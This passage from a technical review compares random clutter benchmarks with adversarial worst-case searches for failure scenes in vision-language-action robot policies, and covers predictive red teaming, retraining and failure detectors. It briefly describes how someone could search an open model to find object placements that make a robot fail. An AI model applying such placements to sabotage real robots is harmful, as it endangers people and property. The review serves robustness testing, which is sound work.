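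*THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested policies on 20 simulated tasks, changing one of 14 factors at a time, such as the colour of the target, the texture of the table or the presence of distractors. Each policy had 25 attempts for each combination of task and factor. The distractors came from a set of 78 everyday objects and the textures from a set of 213. Success typically fell by 30 to 50 per cent when one factor changed, and by at least 75 per cent when all of them changed at once.

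This design shows which kinds of change do the most harm on average. It shows little about the effect of placement, because it combines all attempts with distractors into one figure, regardless of where the objects are.

In *VLATest*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) randomised the choice, position and orientation of both the targets and the distractors. They call this fuzzing, a software-testing term for feeding a program automatically generated inputs. Their generator doesn't use earlier failures to choose new scenes. In the main test, seven models attempted four tasks in 1,000 scenes each, with up to three distractors. Average success was 12.8 per cent for picking up an object, 6.0 per cent for moving it next to another, and about 1 per cent or less for putting it on or into something. A worst-case search would add little here, because the failure rate of a policy that already fails in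 nearly every random scene can't rise much further.

In a separate comparison with 100 scenes for each number of distractors, average success at picking up an object fell from 17.3 per cent with no distractors to 8.3 per cent with four.

Wang and colleagues checked whether they had enough scenes by measuring how much of the table their target positions covered. Ten scenes covered about 10 per cent, 100 covered about 64 per cent and 1,000 covered all of it. Random draws over 100 equal cells would give almost exactly these figures, so each cell probably held the target about ten times in 1,000 scenes. That covers the target's positions well but not whole layouts, because three distractors that can each stand in any of 100 cells have about a million arrangements for each target position.

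Rasouli and colleagues give the fullest recent account of clutter. They score each scene by how much its colours, contrast and edge directions vary, both from the robot's camera and from above. They then sort the scenes into bins by this score and draw equally from each bin. These are the failure rates of the three policies that they ran on all six tasks:

| Policy | Original scenes | Cluttered scenes |
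|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 41% | 76% |
| π0 | 29% | 53% |
| CogACT | 26% | 52% |

Failures became more common as the clutter score rose, but success stopped falling once a scene had about five distractors. This is some evidence that small blind spots were not the main cause of failure in this test, because they would have kept lowering success as distractors were added. If a distractor caused failure in 3 per cent of positions, the chance of at least one randomly placed distractor landing in such a position would rise from about 14 per cent with five distractors to about 31 per cent with 12. However, Rasouli and colleagues kept distractors away from the target, which may have excluded the worst positions.

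Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, built a similar test on the LIBERO tasks, with 416 distractor objects and 950 textures. They generated 2,000 candidate scenes for each of seven kinds of change. The "layout" changes add distractors or move the target, and the "background" changes give the table, walls or floor a new texture. The failure rates on these candidates include:

| Model | Unchanged | Layout | Background |
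|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24% | 68% | 75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 3% | 23% | 8% |
| π0 | 6% | 30% | 22% |
| UniVLA | 5% | 66% | 20% |

The final benchmark excludes scenes that all or most of the models could solve, to make it harder, and contains the remaining 10,030. Its average therefore differs from a failure rate over random scenes, although the filter lowered layout success by only 1.5 to 2.9 percentage points for the last three models in the table.

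OpenVLA-OFT's apparently reassuring result for backgrounds estimates the average effect of a new texture. It can't show whether one particular texture nearly always causes failure, because the final benchmark has 1,076 background scenes and 950 textures, so a typical texture appears about once. Chen and colleagues made the same model fail 76 per cent of the time by optimising the texture of the object it had to handle.

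Newer models score better on this benchmark. The policy in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) succeeded in 82.1 per cent of the layout scenes and 93.3 per cent of the background scenes.

### How a random test can miss a bad region

Suppose that a policy fails 90 per cent of the time when the distractor is in one of the worst 3 per cent of positions, and 10 per cent of the time when it is anywhere else. The average failure rate is

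0.03 · 0.9 + 0.97 · 0.1 = 0.124

or 12.4 per cent. A tester who places the distractor at random n times misses the bad region altogether with probability 0.97ⁿ. This is 0.54 for 20 placements and 0.05 for 100. With 25 attempts, the number that Pumacay and colleagues allow for each task and factor, it is 0.47.

A tester can sample the bad region and still not notice it. In 100 placements with one rollout each, the policy would fail about 12 times, with about three of those failures in the bad region and the other nine or ten scattered over the rest of the table. A policy that failed 12.4 per cent of the time everywhere would have the same average failure rate.

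A tester who saved the positions could do better by rerunning each of the dozen failed placements ten times. Placements in the bad region would fail about nine times out of ten and the others about once, so they would be easy to tell apart. The first 100 rollouts have about a 94 per cent chance of including at least one failure from the bad region. A random test followed by about 120 extra rollouts is therefore a decent search for a region of this size.

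Random testing becomes unreliable when a failure needs two rare conditions at once. Suppose the policy fails only when the distractor is in the worst 3 per cent of positions and the table also has one of the worst 3 per cent of textures. Only 0.09 per cent of scenes meet both conditions. A test of 100 random scenes would include no such scene 91 per cent of the time, and a test of 1,000 would include none 41 per cent of the time. These failures would lower the average success rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A search that can follow a gradual rise in failures towards such a combination has a large advantage.

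### One policy can have many averages

In the 3 per cent example, the average failure rate is 12.4 per cent because every position is equally likely. If people left the distractor in the bad region one time in five, the same policy would fail 26 per cent of the time. If they never left it there, the rate would be 10 per cent.

Rasouli and colleagues' test draws scenes equally from eight bins, grouped by level of clutter. If only 2 per cent of randomly generated scenes fell into the most cluttered bin, equal sampling would raise that share to 12.5 per cent. This is useful for comparing levels of clutter, but the overall average is then taken over more cluttered scenes than the generator produces by itself.

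The range of changes matters even more when many things vary at once. The stronger models rarely failed when Zhao and colleagues varied their 25 numbers only slightly around the default scene, but the models failed consistently in most scenes when the numbers varied across their full ranges.

This is to be expected with 25 numbers. Suppose that 90 per cent of each number's range is harmless and the policy fails if any number falls in the other 10 per cent. A uniformly drawn scene is then harmless with probability

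0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.07

so the policy fails in 93 per cent of scenes, although it copes with most of the range of every single number.

Changes can also do more harm together than their separate effects suggest. Suppose that a policy succeeds in 95 per cent of unchanged scenes, 80 per cent with distractors and 85 per cent with different lighting. If each change multiplies the success rate by its own factor, both together should give

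0.80 · 0.85 / 0.95 ≈ 0.72

Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each single change and each pair of changes, and compared the results for pairs with predictions from the equivalent of this formula. The policy consistently did worse than predicted. A benchmark that changes one factor at a time is therefore likely to overstate a policy's safety when several factors change.

Two random tests on the same benchmark can rank the same models in opposite orders. In An and colleagues' maps, UniVLA failed less often than π0, and π0 less often than OpenVLA-OFT. In Fei and colleagues' layout test, OpenVLA-OFT failed least and UniVLA by far the most, probably because this test also moves the target. When Fei and colleagues tested added distractors and moved targets separately, UniVLA and π0 were among five models whose performance dropped little with added distractors and much more with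 a moved target.

Even so, "little" is hard to reconcile with An and colleagues' result for π0, which suggests that one distractor adds around 20 percentage points to its failure rate. The two studies used different objects and may have placed them differently, and the choice of object can matter a lot. *LENS* (2026) added copies of the target to LIBERO-Spatial scenes, and π0.5's success rate fell from 85 to 50 per cent over 100 rollouts. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between distractors that resembled the target and ones that didn't, but in two of their four tasks the models succeeded so rarely that a difference would have been hard to detect.

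A newer benchmark, *InstructMove* (2026), focuses on pick-and-place scenes where several objects could plausibly be the target, so the policy needs the instruction to identify the right one. Unlike a plain success rate, its scoring separates the choice of object from the movement.

### Do the two measures rank policies differently?

Random clutter tests and worst-case search can, in principle, easily rank two policies in opposite orders. The policy in the 3 per cent example fails 12.4 per cent of the time on average and 90 per cent of the time in the worst case. A second policy that fails 15 per cent of the time everywhere is worse on average but far better in the worst case.

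The clearest real example comes from Eva-VLA, where UniVLA beat OpenVLA-OFT with a randomly placed picture but lost to it with an optimised one, by seven or eight percentage points each time. If each figure comes from 50 trials on each of 40 tasks, its standard error is about one percentage point, so chance in the trials can't explain either gap. But the search may have worked less well against OpenVLA-OFT, whose true worst-case failure rate could still be higher than UniVLA's.

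Zhao and colleagues found what looks like another reversal. They retrained one copy of OpenVLA-OFT on scenes drawn near the default and another on scenes from Q-DEG. The near-default copy did better on test scenes from random sampling, succeeding 82.3 per cent of the time compared with 78.1 per cent for the Q-DEG copy, but worse on test scenes from CMA-ES, at 52.5 per cent compared with 75.8 per cent.

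The first gap is probably four rollouts out of 96, which could easily be chance. The second is much too large to be chance. The random scenes therefore failed to reveal a big difference between the two copies, but they didn't clearly rank them in the wrong order.

Each model's test set leaves out scenes where that model failed all four times, so comparisons between models can wrongly reverse their ranking. π0.5 does best on the default tasks but looks worse than π0-FAST when each is tested on the Q-DEG scenes found for it, perhaps partly because π0-FAST's hardest scenes are missing.

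Policies with similar average success rates can also fail in different scenes. In Rasouli and colleagues' test, CogACT succeeded in 48 per cent of cluttered scenes, π0 in 47 per cent, and at least one of the three main policies in about 67 per cent. CogACT and π0 must therefore both have succeeded in at least 28 per cent of scenes (48 + 47 − 67), or 58 per cent of CogACT's successes. The paper gives this overlap as about 45 per cent of CogACT's successes, which is too low to be consistent with the other figures. The 45 per cent is probably a share of the scenes that at least one of the three policies solved, which would be about 30 per cent of all scenes.

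On that reading, CogACT succeeded where π0 failed in about 18 per cent of scenes, and the reverse happened in about 17 per cent. Some of this disagreement is probably chance, since a policy that acts partly at random can succeed on one run and fail on another in the same scene. Running each policy twice on the same scenes would show how much. Any disagreement beyond that would mean that the two policies have different weak points, which their nearly equal averages hide.

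### What makes two worst-case figures comparable

A search reports the worst scene it found, so the figure depends on how many scenes it tried. If it draws N scenes at random, the chance that none of them falls in the worst fraction q of all scenes is (1 − q)ᴺ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

q ≈ 3 / N

A random search of 100 scenes will probably include at least one of the worst 3 per cent, and a search of 1,000 at least one of the worst 0.3 per cent. Suppose a policy fails 60 per cent of the time at the edge of the worst 3 per cent and 90 per cent of the time at the edge of the worst 0.3 per cent. Two laboratories testing this policy, one with 100 scenes and the other with 1,000, could report worst-case failure rates 30 percentage points apart. A good optimiser finds worse scenes than random search does after testing the same number, so the result also depends on the search method.

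The range of scenes a test allows can matter as much as how it searches them. If a policy fails only when a distractor is within 8 cm of the target, a laboratory that keeps distractors at least 10 cm away will never find the failure, however long it searches.

Worst-case failure rates also depend on how a study combines its results. Eva-VLA searches each task separately and averages the results. If a policy fails 90 per cent of the time in one task's worst scene and 50 per cent of the time in the worst scenes of nine other tasks, the average is 54 per cent and the maximum is 90 per cent. A paper could reasonably call either figure the worst case. Averaging also complicates comparisons between An and colleagues' blind spots. OpenVLA-OFT's covers about five times as much of the table as UniVLA's, and a larger region usually includes milder positions, so the failure rates inside the two regions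 aren't directly comparable.

The figure must also come from fresh rollouts, because a search tends to pick scenes that looked worse than they are. Random tests have the opposite problem when only the successes are rerun, because those scenes tend to look easier than they are. Wang and colleagues reran the 1,434 scenes in which models had succeeded, with brighter or dimmer light. Overall, 61 per cent of the reruns succeeded, but only 17 and 19 per cent did for the two versions of Octo. Wang and colleagues suggest that Octo had seen too little variety in training. But Octo uses random noise to generate its actions and had originally succeeded in only about 1 per cent of scenes, so many of those successes may have been lucky. Reruns under the original light might have failed just as often.

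A report should therefore state:

- the permitted scenes, with the objects, textures, ranges and minimum distances, and how the tester checked that the task was still possible
- whether the figure describes one scene, a region or an average over tasks, and how large any region is
- the search method, the number of scenes tried, the rollouts per scene and the number of restarts
- the number of fresh rollouts behind the final figure, and its margin of error
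- the failure rates of the same policy with no distractor and with scenes drawn at random from the same set
- the version of the policy, the time limit and the test for success

Even when two reports agree on all of this, each figure is only a lower bound on a policy's worst-case failure rate. Suppose that one search finds a scene where policy A fails 60 per cent of the time, and another finds a scene where policy B fails 75 per cent of the time. If A fails 85 per cent of the time in B's scene, its worst case is at least 85 per cent, and A no longer looks safer than B. Laboratories can reduce this problem by pooling the scenes they find and running every policy in all of them. Testing two policies on 50 pooled scenes, with 20 rollouts per policy in each scene, takes only 2,000 rollouts.

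### What random tests and searches can each establish

A single confirmed failure scene proves that a policy can fail badly under the stated conditions, and such a scene may exist even when random tests show a low failure rate. Worst-case search can't measure how common these scenes are, because it deliberately targets scenes where failure is likely.

A random test can put an upper bound on how common bad scenes are. If a tester draws 100 scenes at random, runs the policy many times in each, and finds none with a failure rate above 50 per cent, then with 95 per cent confidence at most about 3 per cent of scenes under that distribution are that bad. A search that finds no bad scenes offers no such guarantee, because it may have got stuck. It still complements the random test well, because the worst scene it finds gives a lower bound on how bad a scene can be.

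An average is also easier to check on a real robot, because the tester doesn't have to recreate one exact scene. Pumacay and colleagues repeated four of their tasks with a real arm, using separate copies of one policy for simulation and reality. Success rates in the two settings were correlated under the same kinds of change, with an R² of 0.614.

Random scenes can also be useful for training. Rasouli and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on a real arm, first with no distractors in the demonstrations and then with randomly arranged ones added. The success rate over 216 test scenes rose from 47 to 65 per cent. This gain supports the suspicion that An and colleagues' retraining helped partly because the demonstrations contained distractors, regardless of where they were placed.

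## What simulated worst cases say about robots in use

Suppose a search finds a place on a simulated table where a mug makes the robot fail nine times out of ten. Three more things have to be true before the owner of a real robot needs to worry about that mug:

- the failure also happens on a real arm
- someone could plausibly leave a mug there
- the robot runs the policy that the search tested, or one that fails in the same places

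The evidence for the first is limited. An and colleagues mapped blind spots only in simulation. The real-arm trials in the Eva-VLA, Q-DEG and printed-texture studies lacked the controls needed to settle the question.

A direct test would take only 200 trials on a real arm, with ten attempts at each of 20 distractor positions, the ten worst from simulation and ten chosen at random. If the real failure rates were 60 per cent at the worst positions and 25 per cent at the random ones, the gap would be more than five times its standard error.

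Two studies from Google DeepMind compare predictions of average success under a given kind of change with the results of hundreds of real trials. They don't search for the worst scene, but they show how well a substitute for testing on a real robot can work.

### Predicting failures from edited photographs

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, predicted how much various changes to a scene would harm a real robot's performance, without running the robot in the changed scenes. Their method, RoboART, works on photographs:

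1. Take pictures from the start of ordinary attempts and tell an image editor what to change, for example to add a person near the table.
2. Make four versions of each picture. A vision-language model picks the best one, or rejects all four if none shows the change properly.
3. Give each edited picture to the policy, and measure how far the policy's internal activations are from those for similar ordinary pictures.
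4. Count the picture as an anomaly if the distance exceeds a threshold.

The prediction is then

success rate = 1 − share of anomalies

The threshold is set so that about 35 per cent of pictures of ordinary scenes exceed it and count as anomalies, because the two policies tested succeeded about 65 per cent of the time in those scenes. If 80 out of 100 pictures edited to show a blue table exceed it, the predicted success rate with a blue table is 20 per cent.

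This rule is crude because the ordinary pictures that look most unusual to the policy may not be the ones where it fails, and failures may not rise in proportion to anomalies. Majumdar and colleagues therefore checked it with more than 500 trials on a Kuka arm that had to grasp objects. They tested two diffusion policies, one of them a hybrid that left some movements to a motion planner, in twelve conditions: three colours of light, three colours of table, four distractors (two bins, a laptop and a candle), a person near the table, and a change in the table's height. Each policy made at least 20 attempts in each condition.

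| | Hybrid policy | Plain diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of predicted and real success | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Mean error in predicted success rate | 10 points | 19 points |

Majumdar and colleagues say the errors are roughly as large as the noise in 20 trials. That is fair for the hybrid policy, but the predictions for the other policy must often have been wrong, because sampling noise from 20 real attempts and 100 edited pictures per condition would produce a mean error of at most about 10 points.

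An error of 19 points is also large compared with the likely range of success rates. If the true rates were spread evenly between 10 and 65 per cent, guessing 37.5 per cent every time would give an average error of only 14 points. The rank correlations are better evidence for the method, because a constant guess produces no ranking.

The image editor doesn't seem to be the main source of error. With real photographs of the changed scenes, the mean errors were 20 and 21 points, though there were only about 20 photographs per condition.

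The distractors and the person did little harm to the hybrid policy. Coloured lights and tables did more, and changing the table's height by a few centimetres lowered success from about 65 to about 10 per cent. The test didn't systematically vary where each distractor stood, so the policy may still fail when distractors are in particular positions. RoboART could compare positions by editing the same mug into 49 places, but it uses only the first picture of each attempt, and moving a mug slightly may barely change the policy's activations.

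Majumdar and colleagues also used the predictions to choose training data. They collected about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions predicted to be worst (blue light, a blue table and the changed height) and retrained the hybrid policy. Its success rate in those conditions rose by a factor of two to seven. The largest factor partly reflects a low starting point, since a sevenfold rise is possible only from a success rate of 14 per cent or less.

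Success also rose two- to fivefold in the other lighting and background conditions, for which they had collected no new data. As with An and colleagues' retraining, comparison with a copy of the policy trained on the same number of demonstrations from random conditions would show how much the targeting contributed.

### Running the policy inside a video model

RoboART uses still pictures, while *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy act in a generated video. The simulator is Veo 2, Google's video generator, trained further on robot recordings. It takes the current images from four cameras and the robot's planned movements, and generates what the cameras would see next. The policy plans its next movements from those images, and the loop continues for eight seconds. People watch the video and judge whether the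 robot succeeded.

The researchers tested eight versions of Google's own VLA model, Gemini Robotics On-Device, and compared the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials on a two-armed robot. In ordinary scenes, the simulator ranked the versions accurately but predicted success rates that were too low.

To test unfamiliar scenes, they edited the starting image to add a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy or a new object for the robot to handle. They then rebuilt these scenes on a real table. For the best version of the policy, the simulator predicted that the toys would do the least harm and the new object the most, and the real results were broadly similar. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, but with only four kinds of change, unrelated numbers would have a correlation at least this high about 7 per cent of the time.

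They also measured how badly the simulator misranked conditions. For each condition, they took the largest real difference in success between it and any condition the simulator ranked on the wrong side of it. These differences averaged 0.06, so the simulator confused only conditions of fairly similar difficulty.

The study also has the clearest examples of simulated failures that happened again on a real robot. Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes that contained a hazard and ran the policy in them. The robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it shut a laptop's lid on a pair of scissors when told to close the laptop. Both failures recurred when the researchers rebuilt the scenes with real props. The study gives examples but no overall count, so it's hard to know how many of the simulated failures would recur.

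In some of the generated videos, the policy also moved toward a familiar object instead of the unfamiliar one named in its instruction, such as a banana instead of a pink brush. Ordinary objects may therefore mislead both a company's own model and open research models.

A worst-case search needs accurate predictions for individual scenes, which is harder than predicting averages. The video model still has trouble with contact, particularly with small objects, and in one video a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another. The model could still help narrow down which scenes to test on a real robot. For example, a tester could run the policy in the video model with a mug in each of 49 places, then try the five worst placements and five random ones on the real arm.

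### From the tested scene and policy to a particular robot

The chance of a bad scene arising depends on what the search varied. π0.5's blind spot covered about 11 per cent of the simulated table, so a mug put down at random would land in it about one time in nine. A pattern optimised pixel by pixel will almost never appear unless someone prints it. When a search varies 25 numbers at once, the combination it finds may be very rare even if each value is ordinary.

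Some harmful changes don't involve clutter. For example, moving an arm to a slightly higher or lower bench could have much the same effect as the height change that most harmed Majumdar and colleagues' hybrid policy.

The deployed policy may also differ from the tested one. Most of the searches tested open research models, such as OpenVLA and UniVLA, or the company-developed π models, whose weights anyone can download. Google's researchers tested the company's own model, Gemini Robotics.

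Even an owner who downloads an open model will probably have to change it. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) set up a published version of π0 on a Franka arm, but it never succeeded in preliminary tests, so they had to fine-tune it on 20 demonstrations. An and colleagues' two maps for π0.5 suggest that fine-tuning can change the blind spots. A published map therefore shows the owner that such policies can have blind spots, but not where to expect them. The search has to be run on the version on the owner's robot, and repeated after every update.

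All the physical trials described here took place in research settings, so they can't show how often ordinary objects cause robots in use to make mistakes. Incident reports may not help much either, because a report that a robot arm dropped a bowl is unlikely to record where an unrelated mug stood.

The robot's logs would be more useful. A robot that makes 200 attempts a day and saves the first picture and the outcome of each produces 6,000 records in a month. If the clutter moves, the owner could use these records to map failures by position without extra trials.

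### The same average in three situations

The policy described earlier fails 90 per cent of the time with a distractor in the worst 3 per cent of positions and 10 per cent of the time otherwise, for an average of 12.4 per cent. How relevant this average is to an owner depends on how the distractor gets into its position.

If people move things between attempts, as in a busy kitchen, each robot fails in about 12 of every 100 attempts. Trying again usually works because the clutter has changed.

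If the distractor is a kettle that never moves, a few sites have a much higher failure rate than the rest. Out of 1,000 sites with kettles in random places, the robot fails 10 per cent of the time at about 970 and 90 per cent of the time at about 30. The average over all sites is still 12.4 per cent. A pilot at 20 sites has a 54 per cent chance of including none of the sites with the higher failure rate.

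Someone who wants the robot to fail can put the object in the bad region, so the average over random positions no longer matters. They first have to find that region. They could search a copy of an open model in simulation, provided that its failures carry over to the real robot, or try random places on the real table, which would take about 33 tries on average.

| How the object gets there | Failures in 100 attempts | Chance that three attempts in a row fail |
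|---|---|---|
| It moves at random before every attempt | about 12 at every site | 0.2% |
| It stays in one random place | 10 at most sites, 90 at a few | 2.3% averaged over sites, 73% at a bad one |
| Someone puts it in the bad region | 90 | 73% |

The kettle may be the easiest problem to fix, since moving it may be enough. An owner will soon notice that the robot fails nine times out of ten, but has little reason to suspect a kettle that the robot never touches.

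A remedy can also reduce failures in changing clutter without protecting against deliberate placement. Suppose retraining lowers the failure rate outside the bad region from 10 to 4 per cent but leaves it at 90 per cent inside. The average falls from 12.4 to 6.6 per cent, so robots in changing clutter fail about half as often. But someone who deliberately places the object in the bad region still makes the robot fail 90 per cent of the time.

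### Training on edited scenes

In *Improving Robotic Manipulation Robustness via NICE Scene Surgery*, Pakdamansavoji, Pourkeshavarz and colleagues (2025) train a policy to ignore distractors by editing the pictures in its demonstrations. Their method, NICE, finds the objects in each picture, leaves the target unchanged, and removes distractors, changes their textures or replaces them with other objects. Everything else stays where it was, so the recorded movements still suit the edited pictures.

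They fine-tuned four copies of π0 on different data and gave each 216 attempts on a real arm, with between 0 and 16 distractors on the table:

| Training data | Success | Touched a distractor | Reached for a wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations without distractors | 47% | 38% | 34% |
| The same, plus real scenes with eight distractors | 53% | 22% | 16% |
| The same, plus real scenes at many levels of clutter | 65% | 27% | 14% |
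| The same, plus NICE's edits of the eight-distractor scenes | 64% | 15% | 10% |

(Each of the last three rows adds its scenes to the data in the first row. The success rates in the first and third rows match the ones that Rasouli and colleagues report for π0, so the two papers probably describe the same trials.)

Training on the edited scenes raised success by 11 percentage points over training on the real scenes they came from. That gain is a little more than twice its standard error, while the reductions in collisions and wrong reaches are each slightly less than twice their standard errors. The benefit is probably real, but its size is uncertain. NICE also turned nine scenes per skill into 54, so some of the gain may come from training on the same movements more often.

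NICE doesn't move distractors, so it can't directly target a positional blind spot. Pakdamansavoji and colleagues leave rearranging and adding objects to future work, because a new object might block the recorded movement. Editing a mug into a blind spot that is clear of the arm's path could be an easier alternative to An and colleagues' method, which needs a person to steer the arm through new demonstrations. But if the mug blocks the path, the robot has to learn a different movement, which image editing can't provide.

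### Detecting a failure before it happens

A policy that is about to fail may do less harm if the robot stops in time. Rajaprakash and colleagues build on a method called SAFE, in which a small network uses the policy's activations to estimate, at each moment, the risk that the attempt will fail. The robot raises an alarm if the estimate exceeds a threshold based on how high the estimates normally get at that point in successful attempts.

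SAFE learns from ordinary attempts, so a distractor can change the risk estimates and make the threshold unreliable. SAFECAST adds attempts with distractors and reworded instructions, both when training the network and when setting the threshold. These are the F1 scores, averaged over nine settings of the alarm's sensitivity:

| Policy | Always raising an alarm | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
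| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST does better than SAFE for every policy, but for π0 on the real arm its F1 is 0.54, below the 0.73 of an alarm that always sounds. The constant alarm scores well because the robot failed often, and its F1 implies failure in about 58 per cent of attempts. Such an alarm is useless in practice, so a detector with a lower score could still be worth having, but 0.54 is poor. The network for π0 learned from only 76 real attempts, and more data might help. F1 also scores each attempt as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the alarm came before the arm knocked something over.

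Even a weak detector could identify a site with a badly placed kettle. Suppose it raises an alarm in 60 per cent of failed attempts and 20 per cent of successful ones. A robot that fails 10 per cent of the time would then trigger an alarm in 24 per cent of attempts, and one that fails 90 per cent of the time would trigger it in 56 per cent. Over 50 attempts, that is about 12 alarms compared with 28. If the clutter changes with every attempt, there is no such pattern to find, so the detector has to classify each attempt correctly.

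Rajaprakash and colleagues warn that detection may get worse when the scene changes in ways the added attempts didn't cover. Worst-case search could supply some of those missing scenes.

### Searching again after retraining

Of the retraining studies described here, An and colleagues' comes closest to repeating the search after retraining. They retrained π0.5 three times and after each round reported results for the whole table, which would reveal both old and new blind spots. The log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much the bad region stands out, fell from 950 to 8.2, then 3.5, then 2.6.

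The failure rate in the worst region was roughly 90 per cent before retraining. A ratio of 8.2 would mean a rate of about 20 per cent if that region was still as large, or about 40 per cent if it was a single square. After the second and third rounds, the ratio was no higher than the worst of 196 squares would reach by chance on a table with no blind spots. Moran's I was still about 0.2, so some weak clustering probably remained.

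This result is encouraging, but it comes from one policy in simulation, and the maps vary only the distractor's position. A new map with a different object would show whether π0.5 had learned to ignore distractors in general.

The other studies provide less evidence. It isn't clear whether the Eva-VLA team searched again after retraining. Majumdar and colleagues tested their retrained policy in conditions from the original list and left a multi-round search to future work.

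Zhao and colleagues tested their retrained policies only on scenes found by searching against the original policies. After retraining on Q-DEG's scenes, π0.5 still failed 42 per cent of the time in the scenes from plain CMA-ES, down from 45 per cent. A new search against the retrained π0.5 could start from those scenes and look for worse ones.
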